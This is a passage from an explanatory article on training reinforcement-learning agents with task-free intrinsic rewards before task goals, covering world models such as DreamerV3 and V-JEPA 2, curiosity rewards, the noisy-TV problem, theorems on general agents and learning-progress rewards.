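# Training agents on prediction, learning progress and empowerment before task goals

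## What the proposal says and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, normally calculated by a rule that engineers write for one task, such as scoring points in a game or moving a robot's gripper closer to an object it should pick up. Some researchers propose giving the agent a long period of training without any task before introducing task goals. During this period, it learns to predict what its environment will do, practises where its predictions are still improving, and seeks situations from which it can still reach many outcomes. The objectives of this stage are *base objectives* in the sense that they come first (in writing on "mesa-objectives", the phrase means the loss that drives training), and the stage is a form of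 *pre-training*.

For example, a robot arm might spend its first weeks at a table with wooden blocks, a cup, a box and a drawer, without being given a task. The arm moves, a camera records the results, and the recordings are used to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the arm takes a given action in the current situation. The arm is rewarded for improving this model. At first almost every push improves it. After some thousands of pushes the model predicts the blocks well, so practice with them brings little reward, and the arm turns to the drawer, which sticks and opens only when pulled straight. Another part of the reward favours situations in which the arm can still bring about many different results, so the reward is higher when a block is within reach than when it has fallen behind the table. Someone then tells the arm to tidy up by putting the blocks in the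 box and the cup in the drawer, and shutting the drawer. The hope is that the arm will need little further training, because it already has a model of how blocks slide and has learned movements that work on drawers.

Two papers from late 2026 state versions of this idea. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with two levels. The lower level first acts without a valid goal, and its reward combines learning progress, prediction error and diversity of outcomes. This stage gathers varied experience for the world model and gives the lower level some motor competence before it has to follow goals. A slower, higher level then starts to set goals for it. Belikov proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, argue that exploration without a task is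 valuable because it builds a world model that lets an agent take on new tasks with little or no practice at them. They test this claim with 24 task-free rewards.

Some parts of the proposal could hold even if others fail. Prediction doesn't always bring control. For example, a robot arm could learn to predict the patch of sunlight that crosses its table every afternoon without gaining any power over it. Csaky (2026) treats the connection as a hypothesis in *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft that also combines prediction, learning progress and control. Csaky expects that across a wide range of tasks, though not in all environments, whatever speeds up learning will usually increase useful control, and vice versa. Gains in prediction that bring no gain in control on important tasks would count against this hypothesis.

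### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, in this case the room and its contents. Its *state* at a given moment is the full description of how things stand, such as where each block lies and how far the drawer is open. The arm receives only a camera picture and readings from its joints, so in practice it works from observations of the state. An *action* is something the agent can do at one time step, such as closing the gripper. After each action the environment moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the agent receives a *reward*. The rule that selects actions, given the state, is the *policy*, written π. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards:

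$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π.

The formula allows rewards from any source. A *task reward*, also called an extrinsic reward, measures how well the agent does something its designers want, such as one point for every block in the box. An *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience and models, with no task specified, such as the drop in the world model's error after the last push. The same learning algorithm can work with either kind.

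In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008) distinguish intrinsic from internal motivation using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works hard to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, since nobody else is applying pressure, but the motive is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the work itself. For machines, they define an intrinsic reward as one that depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, without regard to what the signals stand for. A reward for keeping a robot's battery full is therefore not intrinsic, even though the battery is inside the robot, because the designer had to know which signal was the battery.

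*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that an agent trained this way has no fixed task, but an engineered signal such as prediction error or novelty still determines what counts as progress. Designers still have to judge which kinds of experience are worth having, instead of which task matters.

### What is supposed to go wrong with a task reward from the start

Engineers would ordinarily give the arm a point when the room is tidy, nothing otherwise, and let it try. The first difficulty is that the arm may never earn the point. Suppose that tidying took only twelve correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An arm that moved at random would succeed about once in 17 million attempts, and it would have nothing to learn from until then. This is the problem of *sparse reward*. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement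 learning*, illustrate it with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, and where simple random exploration makes almost no progress. Engineers can add smaller rewards along the way, but this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in ways they did not foresee. It is also sometimes circular, since they can't reward a robot for each step along the shortest path to a door unless someone has already found that path.

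Another complaint is that agents learn narrow skills. Aubret and colleagues write that an agent that has learned to grasp a round object will typically fail to grasp a square one, and that its behaviours are hard to reuse even within a single task. Skills also build on one another. A robot should be able to grasp an object before it learns to put it in a box, but a single reward for the finished job does nothing to arrange that order. The same survey describes an alternative to pre-training, in which a policy takes the goal as an additional input and trains on many goals at once. Such a policy can generalise across goals if the designers describe them well. Some of the proposal's promised benefits may therefore come from variety in training, whatever its source.

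The most troubling difficulty is that an agent can look excellent until conditions change. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In *Pong* the computer's paddle follows the ball, so trained agents come to rely on the paddle's height to judge the ball's height. If the paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, the agent plays worse, although the game is no harder. The researchers compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games, each with one altered version. The agents had trained on 200 million frames, while the people had trained for 10 to 15 minutes. People did better on the altered version in 13 games and worse in two. IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard algorithms in that comparison, lost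 more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15.

The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figure probably overstates the damage an arbitrary change would do. On a broader set of about 30 alterations, every agent did worse than on the original games, but IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. None of the agents had pre-training of the proposed kind, so the results don't show whether it would help. Blüml and colleagues instead look for a remedy in agents that represent the screen as a set of objects. Those agents coped with changes of colour but still did badly on most changes to how a game plays.

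### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Several of the base objectives come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the average amount of information one needs in order to settle the value of something uncertain. For a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_{x}p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

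Entropy calculated with a base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of $X$ minus the entropy that remains, on average, after one learns $Y$:

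$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so $X$ and $Y$ provide the same amount of information about each other, and it is zero when they are independent.

*Channel capacity* belongs to the theory of communication, where a sender puts a signal $A$ into a channel and a receiver gets $S'$ at the other end, perhaps with noise. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal. The capacity is the most that any pattern of use can achieve:

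$$C=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S')$$

We can treat the robot arm's action as the signal sent and the next state of the room as the signal received. Suppose the arm pushes a cup one step left, right, forwards or backwards with equal probability. In the middle of the table, each push leads to a different position, so the cup's new position has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the push removes all uncertainty about that position, so the mutual information between them is also 2 bits.

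If the cup is in a corner, walls block two of the pushes and the cup stays where it is. Three outcomes remain, with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and the entropy drops to 1.5 bits. The arm can raise the entropy to the capacity, $\log_2 3$ or about 1.58 bits, by choosing its pushes so that all three outcomes are equally likely. In the last case, the table shakes so violently that the cup lands in one of four places at random, whatever the arm does.

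| Situation of the cup | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy left, given the push | Mutual information | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Corner | 1.5 bits | 0 | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Shaking table | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

Outcomes on the shaking table are as varied as those in the middle of a steady one, but the arm cannot influence them. An agent rewarded for unpredictable outcomes would keep returning to the shaking table, while one rewarded for *empowerment*, the channel capacity from actions to later observations, would stay away from it. The base objectives can therefore favor opposite behavior, so it matters which ones are chosen and how they are weighted.

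### Origins in psychology and robotics

The idea of starting with a childlike mind is as old as AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He hoped the child's brain would contain so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

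Experiments on rats have shown that animals can learn a good deal without reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, those rats needed only a day to catch up with rats that had found food there all along. The proposal has a similar design, with free exploration first and a goal later. Kenneth Craik offered a possible explanation in 1943, in a passage that Keller and colleagues quote. He wrote that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out alternatives before it acts.

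In the 1950s, psychologists at first explained exploration as a drive like hunger. Robert White objected in 1959 that hunger fades once the animal has eaten, whereas exploration does not correct any such deficit in the body. He argued that people and animals have a basic need to deal effectively with their surroundings and find satisfaction in doing so, and called this competence. Harvard University's short biography *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts his view with the psychoanalytic theory of the day, which focused on sex and aggression. Daniel Berlyne started instead from the properties of the stimulus. People explore what is novel, surprising, complex or ambiguous, and he observed that the most rewarding situations lie somewhere between the familiar and the completely new. He also noted that information theory could express all of these properties, which is why Oudeyer and Kaplan built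 their definition for machines on his work. The definition of intrinsic motivation most often quoted today comes from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci (2000), who describe it as doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence".

Rewards for prediction error and learning progress descend from Berlyne's account of curiosity, while rewards for control and for distinct skills are closer to White's idea of competence. Belikov credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods of this kind for reinforcement learning. Much of the later work took place in developmental robotics. In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) dates this field to 2001 and describes it as using child development as a model for robots that acquire skills step by step. Nguyen stresses that children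 also learn from other people, through imitation, instruction and timely help. Turing's suggestion also included an education, but the proposal in its basic form covers only what a child learns by playing alone with toys.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Supporters expect several benefits from task-free training that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that the agent learns later tasks faster. The arm that has spent weeks with blocks and drawers should need fewer attempts to learn tidying than an arm that starts from nothing. Researchers measure this by testing the agent before any practice on the task (*zero-shot* performance) and after a small amount of practice (*few-shot* performance). If pre-training takes a million steps and saves a hundred thousand on one task, it is worthwhile only if the agent goes on to learn many tasks, or if task-free steps take far fewer resources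 than steps that need a task reward.

A stronger claim is that one pre-trained agent can do a wider variety of tasks. The arm should be able to tidy, set out the blocks in a row or fetch the cup. Learning a single task faster does not establish this, since the intrinsic reward may happen to favour the behaviour that task requires. For instance, a reward for varied movement would help an agent learn to run but do little to help it learn to stand still. The right comparison is with an agent that trained on one of the tasks and then had to switch to the others.

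The most ambitious claim is that the behaviour should be robust to changes in the environment, such as heavier blocks, a drawer that opens the other way or moving the arm to another room. Some benefit is to be expected, because an agent that has tried many actions for their own sake has seen more of what can happen than one that has only followed the shortest route to a reward. It should therefore depend less on cues like the opponent's paddle in *Pong*. But the agent still explores in a particular environment, and an accurate model of one room may be wrong about the next. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) objects that intrinsic rewards, like task rewards, remain tied to environments that someone has defined in advance.

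Many experiments cannot measure robustness because of their design. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), the agent first trains to reach states of high empowerment and then gets a task in which only the reward is different, while the layout and the effects of actions stay the same. Success in such a test is evidence about speed, or about range if there are several tasks. A test of robustness has to change the environment after pre-training and compare the agent with one that had the same amount of experience under a task reward.

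## Prediction as an objective: world models and curiosity

The proposal uses prediction in two opposing ways. Engineers train the world model to reduce its prediction errors, but to guide exploration, they often reward the agent for reaching situations where those errors are large or the model is uncertain. The robot arm would pull at the sticking drawer because its model predicts the drawer badly, and training on the new recordings would then improve the model's predictions.

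If the engineers rewarded small errors in both jobs, the arm could collect the highest possible reward by pointing its camera at a blank wall and keeping still. Its predictions would be almost perfect, but its model would contain nothing about blocks or drawers. Researchers call this the dark-room problem, after an imaginary agent that shuts itself in a dark room because nothing unexpected happens there. The engineers therefore need another way to select the experience, such as a task reward, a curiosity reward or a person who supplies the recordings.

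A similar shortcut exists inside the network. World models usually predict a compressed description of what the camera sees, which is trivial if every picture gets the same description. Designers put a good deal of effort into preventing this.

### How a world model works: DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent whose policy trains on imagined experience. Keller and colleagues later used it as the common base for their comparison of 24 task-free rewards. At each time step $t$, the agent's camera delivers a picture $x_t$, and three networks do the central work:

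$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

The *recurrent state* $h_t$ is a running memory. The network $f$ updates it from the previous memory, the previous code $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action. The *encoder* $q$ compresses the new picture into a short code $z_t$. The *dynamics predictor* $p$ predicts that code from the memory alone. Its output $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of the next state. If the arm has just pushed a block to the left, the memory includes the push, and $\hat z_t$ should describe a block slightly further left. A *decoder* is trained to redraw the camera picture from $h_t$ and $z_t$, while two smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

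Training adjusts all these networks together to reduce a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is high when the redrawn picture, the predicted reward or the predicted continuation is wrong. The other losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same:

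$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the guess towards the code. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards the guess and so makes the codes easier to predict.

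Codes that carry no information are the easiest to predict. Training the decoder to reconstruct the image discourages them, because it can't redraw a block from a code that leaves the block out. Taking the maximum with 1 also helps. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, the dynamics and representation losses stop contributing gradients, and training concentrates on reconstructing the image.

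The policy, which Hafner and colleagues call the *actor*, learns inside this model. Training starts from the model state for a stored moment. The actor picks an action, the memory updates, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code in place of a camera picture, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. After 16 steps, a *critic* network estimates how much reward would follow, and training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. The arm could practise thousands of pushes this way without moving. The same method can train the actor to explore if an intrinsic reward replaces the predicted task reward.

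Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and it outperformed methods that specialists had tuned for particular benchmarks. In the video game *Minecraft*, every agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. Finding them requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items in a randomly generated world, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 trained on one graphics processor for nine days without human data, whereas an earlier system needed recordings of human players and 720 graphics processors for the same length of time.

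DreamerV3 had task rewards throughout, so these results are not evidence for task-free training. In a smaller but more relevant experiment in the same paper, the researchers stopped either the task signals (reward and value) or the image reconstruction from shaping the model's internal representations on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which needs no task. The researchers suggest that later versions could pre-train on data without rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this family of models from PlaNet, which searched for a good action at each step instead of training an actor, to DreamerV4. It also lists variants that replace the recurrent network with a transformer.

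### Predicting a description instead of a picture

Reconstructing images forces a model to devote capacity to details that nobody can predict and that seldom matter, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field. An alternative, *latent prediction*, drops the decoder and predicts only the description. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this method on a large scale at Meta. It followed an order close to the proposal's, with prediction from video first, then actions, then goals.

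In the first stage, the model saw more than a million hours of internet video with patches missing, and had to predict the description of those patches. Language models train on text with a comparable objective. The loss is

$$\big\|P(\Delta,E(x))-\mathrm{sg}(\bar E(y))\big\|_1$$

where $x$ is the video with gaps, $y$ the full video, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\Delta$ a marker for where the gaps are. There is no decoder to rule out empty descriptions. Instead, the target comes from $\bar E$, a slowly moving average of the encoder's past settings, and training treats that target as fixed. The encoder therefore can't reduce the loss directly by making its own targets simpler.

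The second stage added actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the changes in the gripper's position from one frame to the next. The recordings had no rewards or task labels, and included failures as well as successes. In the third stage, the researchers gave the robot a picture of the desired result. The system tested many candidate action sequences in the model, favoured those whose predicted outcome was closest to the representation of the goal picture, carried out the first action and planned again.

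They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory, and the table gives the success rates averaged over both.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
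| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

Oddly, the success rate with the box was higher in the pick-and-place task, which includes a grasp, than in grasping alone. With 20 trials per figure, small differences mean little, but the gap between the researchers' model and Octo on the pick-and-place tasks is large. The researchers also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for their own model, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

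The robots still needed a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and the system switched between them on a fixed schedule. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, so the model could not work out the intermediate steps itself. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot data came from people operating an arm by remote control, so curiosity played no part in choosing it. The experiment therefore supports learning prediction before goals, but it does not test whether an agent can gather suitable experience alone.

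The June 2026 survey *World Models* describes this line of work as a shift from generating every detail to learning which parts of the future are predictable. Other researchers have since brought latent prediction into the Dreamer family. NE-Dreamer (2026) predicts the description of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer (2026) matches the model's state to the description of the current one. Keller and colleagues compared both with DreamerV3 after task-free exploration. Reconstruction was generally better when agents worked from images, while R2-Dreamer transferred well when they received joint readings. The case against reconstructing images is therefore not settled, at least in simulated environments of this size.

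### Three ways to reward curiosity

The oldest way to compute a *curiosity reward* is to let the agent act, compare the outcome with the prediction and pay it the error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used

$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a description of the next state, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction of it from the current state and action, and η sets the scale. The description matters a great deal. If it were the raw picture, leaves moving in the wind would keep the error high for ever. The researchers therefore trained the description on a reverse problem: given the states before and after, which action did the agent take? Leaves don't help to answer that question, so the network has no reason to include them.

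In the shooting game *Doom*, an agent started about 350 steps from the only reward on the map. Each method had only three runs. The agent without curiosity never reached the reward, and neither did one whose curiosity worked on raw pixels. The agent with the learned description reached it in two runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity covered about 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early would have limited it to scenery it could already predict.

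Further training on the game's third level also made the agent worse at that level. Its average distance there fell from 319 units, after training on the first level alone, to 98. The agent could not get past a certain obstacle, and once everything before the obstacle had become familiar, it had almost no curiosity reward left to learn from and its behaviour deteriorated.

*Random network distillation* replaces the prediction of the future with an artificial puzzle. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took a neural network $f$ with random settings and never trained it. A second network $\hat f$ learns to copy its output on the pictures the agent has seen, and the reward is the copying error:

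$$r_t=\big\|\hat f(x_{t+1})-f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error in predicting the output of $f$ indicates an unfamiliar picture, even though the output means nothing in itself. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with this reward and no access to the score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. With the score added, the best agent often found 22, after about two billion frames of experience in most of the experiments. The researchers believed this was the first method to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

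*Ensemble disagreement* uses several predictors at once. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained five small networks to predict the description of the next picture. The networks started from different settings and saw the data in different orders. The reward in state $s$ for action $a$ is the variance of their predictions $\mu_k$ around the average $\bar\mu$:

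$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of networks. Where data are plentiful, the networks' predictions agree, so the reward is small. The formula approximates *information gain*, the mutual information between the next observation and the correct model's unknown parameters. An earlier method, VIME, also rewarded information gain about the environment's dynamics.

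Disagreement has a practical advantage over prediction error because the agent can compute it before acting. Computing an error requires an actual outcome, so an agent that follows past errors returns to places that were surprising last time but may no longer be. Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, instead trains its exploration policy in imagination, using an earlier version of Dreamer. It looks for action sequences that should lead to disagreement, carries them out, adds the results to its data and retrains the model.

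Plan2Explore is perhaps the clearest working example of the proposal's order of training. Engineers still have to write a reward function for every task, but only after exploration ends. The system then trains a network to predict that reward from its stored experience, and a new policy is trained on the task inside the world model. In tests on 20 simulated movement tasks, Plan2Explore came close to the performance of Dreamer trained with the task reward from the start, even before Plan2Explore had any practice on the tasks in the environment.

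*Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies the same idea to perception. Its robot system, DySCOVER, collects images for a vision model to learn from, using a world model as one source of curiosity.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on anything random, like the shaking table. In the standard example, the agent has the remote control for a television. Suppose that each press produces a black or a white screen with equal probability, encoded as −1 for black and +1 for white. The best prediction under squared error is the average, 0, so the error is 1 after every press, however long the agent practises.

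Suppose also that the drawer starts with an error of 4, which halves every 50 pulls. After 100 pulls the error is 1, and from then on the television gives more reward. An agent that seeks prediction error will settle on the television just as the drawer is becoming useful. If the reward is instead surprise measured in bits, an agent with a perfect model of the television still receives 1 bit per press on average, the entropy of the outcome.

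The other rewards behave differently. If each member of an ensemble averages its own random sample of the presses, their predictions all approach 0, and the variance between them is about $1/n$ after $n$ presses, even though the next screen remains unpredictable. In random network distillation, $\hat f$ predicts the random network's output on the screen already showing, not which screen will come next. That output is always the same for the same screen, so $\hat f$ soon learns the outputs for both screens. Another method, listed in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), estimates how noisy each outcome is and subtracts the estimate from the error.

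| Reward for pressing the remote | After 100 presses | After 10,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 1 | about 1 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| Random network distillation | near 0 | near 0 |

These figures assume that learning goes well. The subtraction works only as well as the noise estimate. Random network distillation handles two screens easily, but a television showing fresh static never repeats a picture, so the reward fades only as far as the copying network can generalise from one burst of static to the next. An alternative is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the size of that error. In 2018, Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to run at scale.

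Pathak and colleagues' learned description offers partial protection. They filled 40% of the *Doom* agent's view with white noise, and it still reached the goal in every run, while the pixel-based agent struggled. But the agent's actions did not affect that noise. When the agent holds the remote, a change of picture reveals which button it pressed, so training favors a description that includes the screen.

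In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built this case in a maze of nine rooms. The agent received a point for reaching the last room and a curiosity reward for prediction error. Without a television, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a television with a remote slowed learning drastically, whether the agent used the learned description or one from a random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably eventually.

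### Curiosity without a task, and a critical re-test

The maze was a side experiment in the first large test of curiosity as the only reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate them afterwards. They removed the signal that a game has ended because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that tries only to stay alive will score well.

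Agents using the learned description scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using descriptions from a random, untrained network did so in 70%. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down.

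Beating random play is a weak test, and curious agents did worse than random in a few games, including *Ice Hockey*. The researchers attributed the successes to how games are designed. Designers reward players for getting to new places, and death usually sends the player back to the familiar start. In such games, seeking novelty is nearly the same as scoring points. Kitchens and warehouses aren't designed this way, so the results are better evidence about video games than about whether curiosity prepares agents for arbitrary tasks.

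A year later, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) questioned the gains on the hardest games as well. Earlier papers had often changed the learning algorithm along with the exploration reward, which made it difficult to tell which had helped. This study used the same algorithm, Rainbow, throughout and changed only the exploration reward. Recent methods brought no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on the set of seven games that researchers treat as hard to explore. On easier games the added reward sometimes lowered the score, and some methods did worse than *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

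The re-test shows that a high score from a complete system is poor evidence that its curiosity reward helps. The earlier results may still be correct, because Burda and colleagues used a different algorithm and an enormous amount of experience, and curiosity may need both. The agents in the re-test, and those behind most of the record scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, received a task reward as well as a curiosity reward. Whether curiosity helps before an agent is given any task is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing many intrinsic rewards on the same agent.

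### Do general agents need a world model?

Some capable agents have no explicit world model and learn only which actions to take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent must still have learned a model if it is fully general. This result bears on whether to train a model first, which might be unnecessary if agents could become fully general without learning one.

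Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the full state and picks its actions without randomness. It must also handle goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, including goals of the form "achieve this or that". For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

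$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a drawer opens on 70% of pulls. We give the arm a choice of two goals for its next ten pulls, that the drawer opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times, and the arm shows its choice by its first action. For $k=6$, the chances are about 35% and 65%, so a good agent bets on "more than 6". For $k=7$, they are about 62% and 38%, so it bets on "at most 7". Because the bet switches at 7 out of 10, we can infer that the drawer opens about 70% of the time. The arm needed this information to bet well, even though it never had to state the number.

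Longer goals give sharper estimates. For an event with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.07 when $n$ is 101 and 0.007 when $n$ is 10,001. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.01. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 1%, the bound at $n=101$ is 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about the event.

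Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a model, because such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

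Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, so agents may act partly at random and see only part of the state, although estimates from random agents are less precise. The original theorem also assumes that the agent is given its goal explicitly, and the proof relies on varying that goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) deals with an agent that can use only its own history, so any knowledge of the environment must be in its memory.

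These theorems are encouraging for the proposal because they imply that a general agent must learn how its environment behaves. But they don't specify how it must learn this, so they leave open whether training should start with prediction. An agent trained on thousands of rewarded tasks would satisfy them as well as one that started with prediction. The proof also establishes only that the agent's choices contain information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

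The theorem also concerns new goals in a fixed environment. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that cope with changes to the environment itself must have learned something about cause and effect. Suppose a lamp and a fan in the arm's room always come on at the same moment after the arm presses a switch. The agent controlling the arm can achieve any goal involving them without learning whether the lamp triggers the fan or the fan triggers the lamp, because the predictions are the same. But if someone unplugs the lamp, even a perfect predictor of the old room might not be able to predict whether the fan will still turn.

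## Learning progress: seeking what is currently being learned

A reward for prediction error sends the robot arm wherever its model does worst, even if the model can't improve there. A reward for *learning progress* depends instead on how fast the error is falling. In its simplest form, the agent takes its latest errors at an activity, splits them into an older and a newer half, and subtracts the newer average from the older one:

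$$LP=\bar e_{\text{older}}-\bar e_{\text{newer}}$$

Suppose the arm has three activities, and its model makes a yes-or-no prediction before every attempt. The model predicts whether a block will tip over when pushed, whether a wooden disc will land painted side up when flipped, or whether the drawer will open when pulled. The error is the share of predictions that are wrong.

| Activity | Error, older half | Error, newer half | Learning progress |
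|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block (mastered) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Flipping the disc (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pulling the drawer (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would keep pushing the block, and one rewarded for prediction error would keep flipping the disc. An agent rewarded for learning progress would work on the drawer, where its prediction error is still falling. Once that error levels off, the agent switches to another activity where its predictions have begun to improve. It can therefore move from easy activities to harder ones without anybody planning the order.

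The arm has to estimate these averages from a limited number of attempts. With 20 attempts in each half, the disc would appear to yield progress of 0.10 or more nearly a third of the time by chance alone. With 200 in each half, this would happen only about 3% of the time, but the arm would need 400 attempts to judge an activity and would be slow to detect that progress had stopped.

### Compression progress

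Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the idea a very general form. The agent stores its entire history of actions and observations and keeps searching for a shorter program that can reproduce it. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits that each improvement saves:

$$r_{t+1}=C(p_t,h_{t+1})-C(p_{t+1},h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the history up to step $t+1$, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the compression programs before and after the improvement, and $C$ is the number of bits each program needs to reproduce that history. In another version, $C$ also includes the logarithm of the running time, so halving the time lowers $C$ as much as saving one bit.

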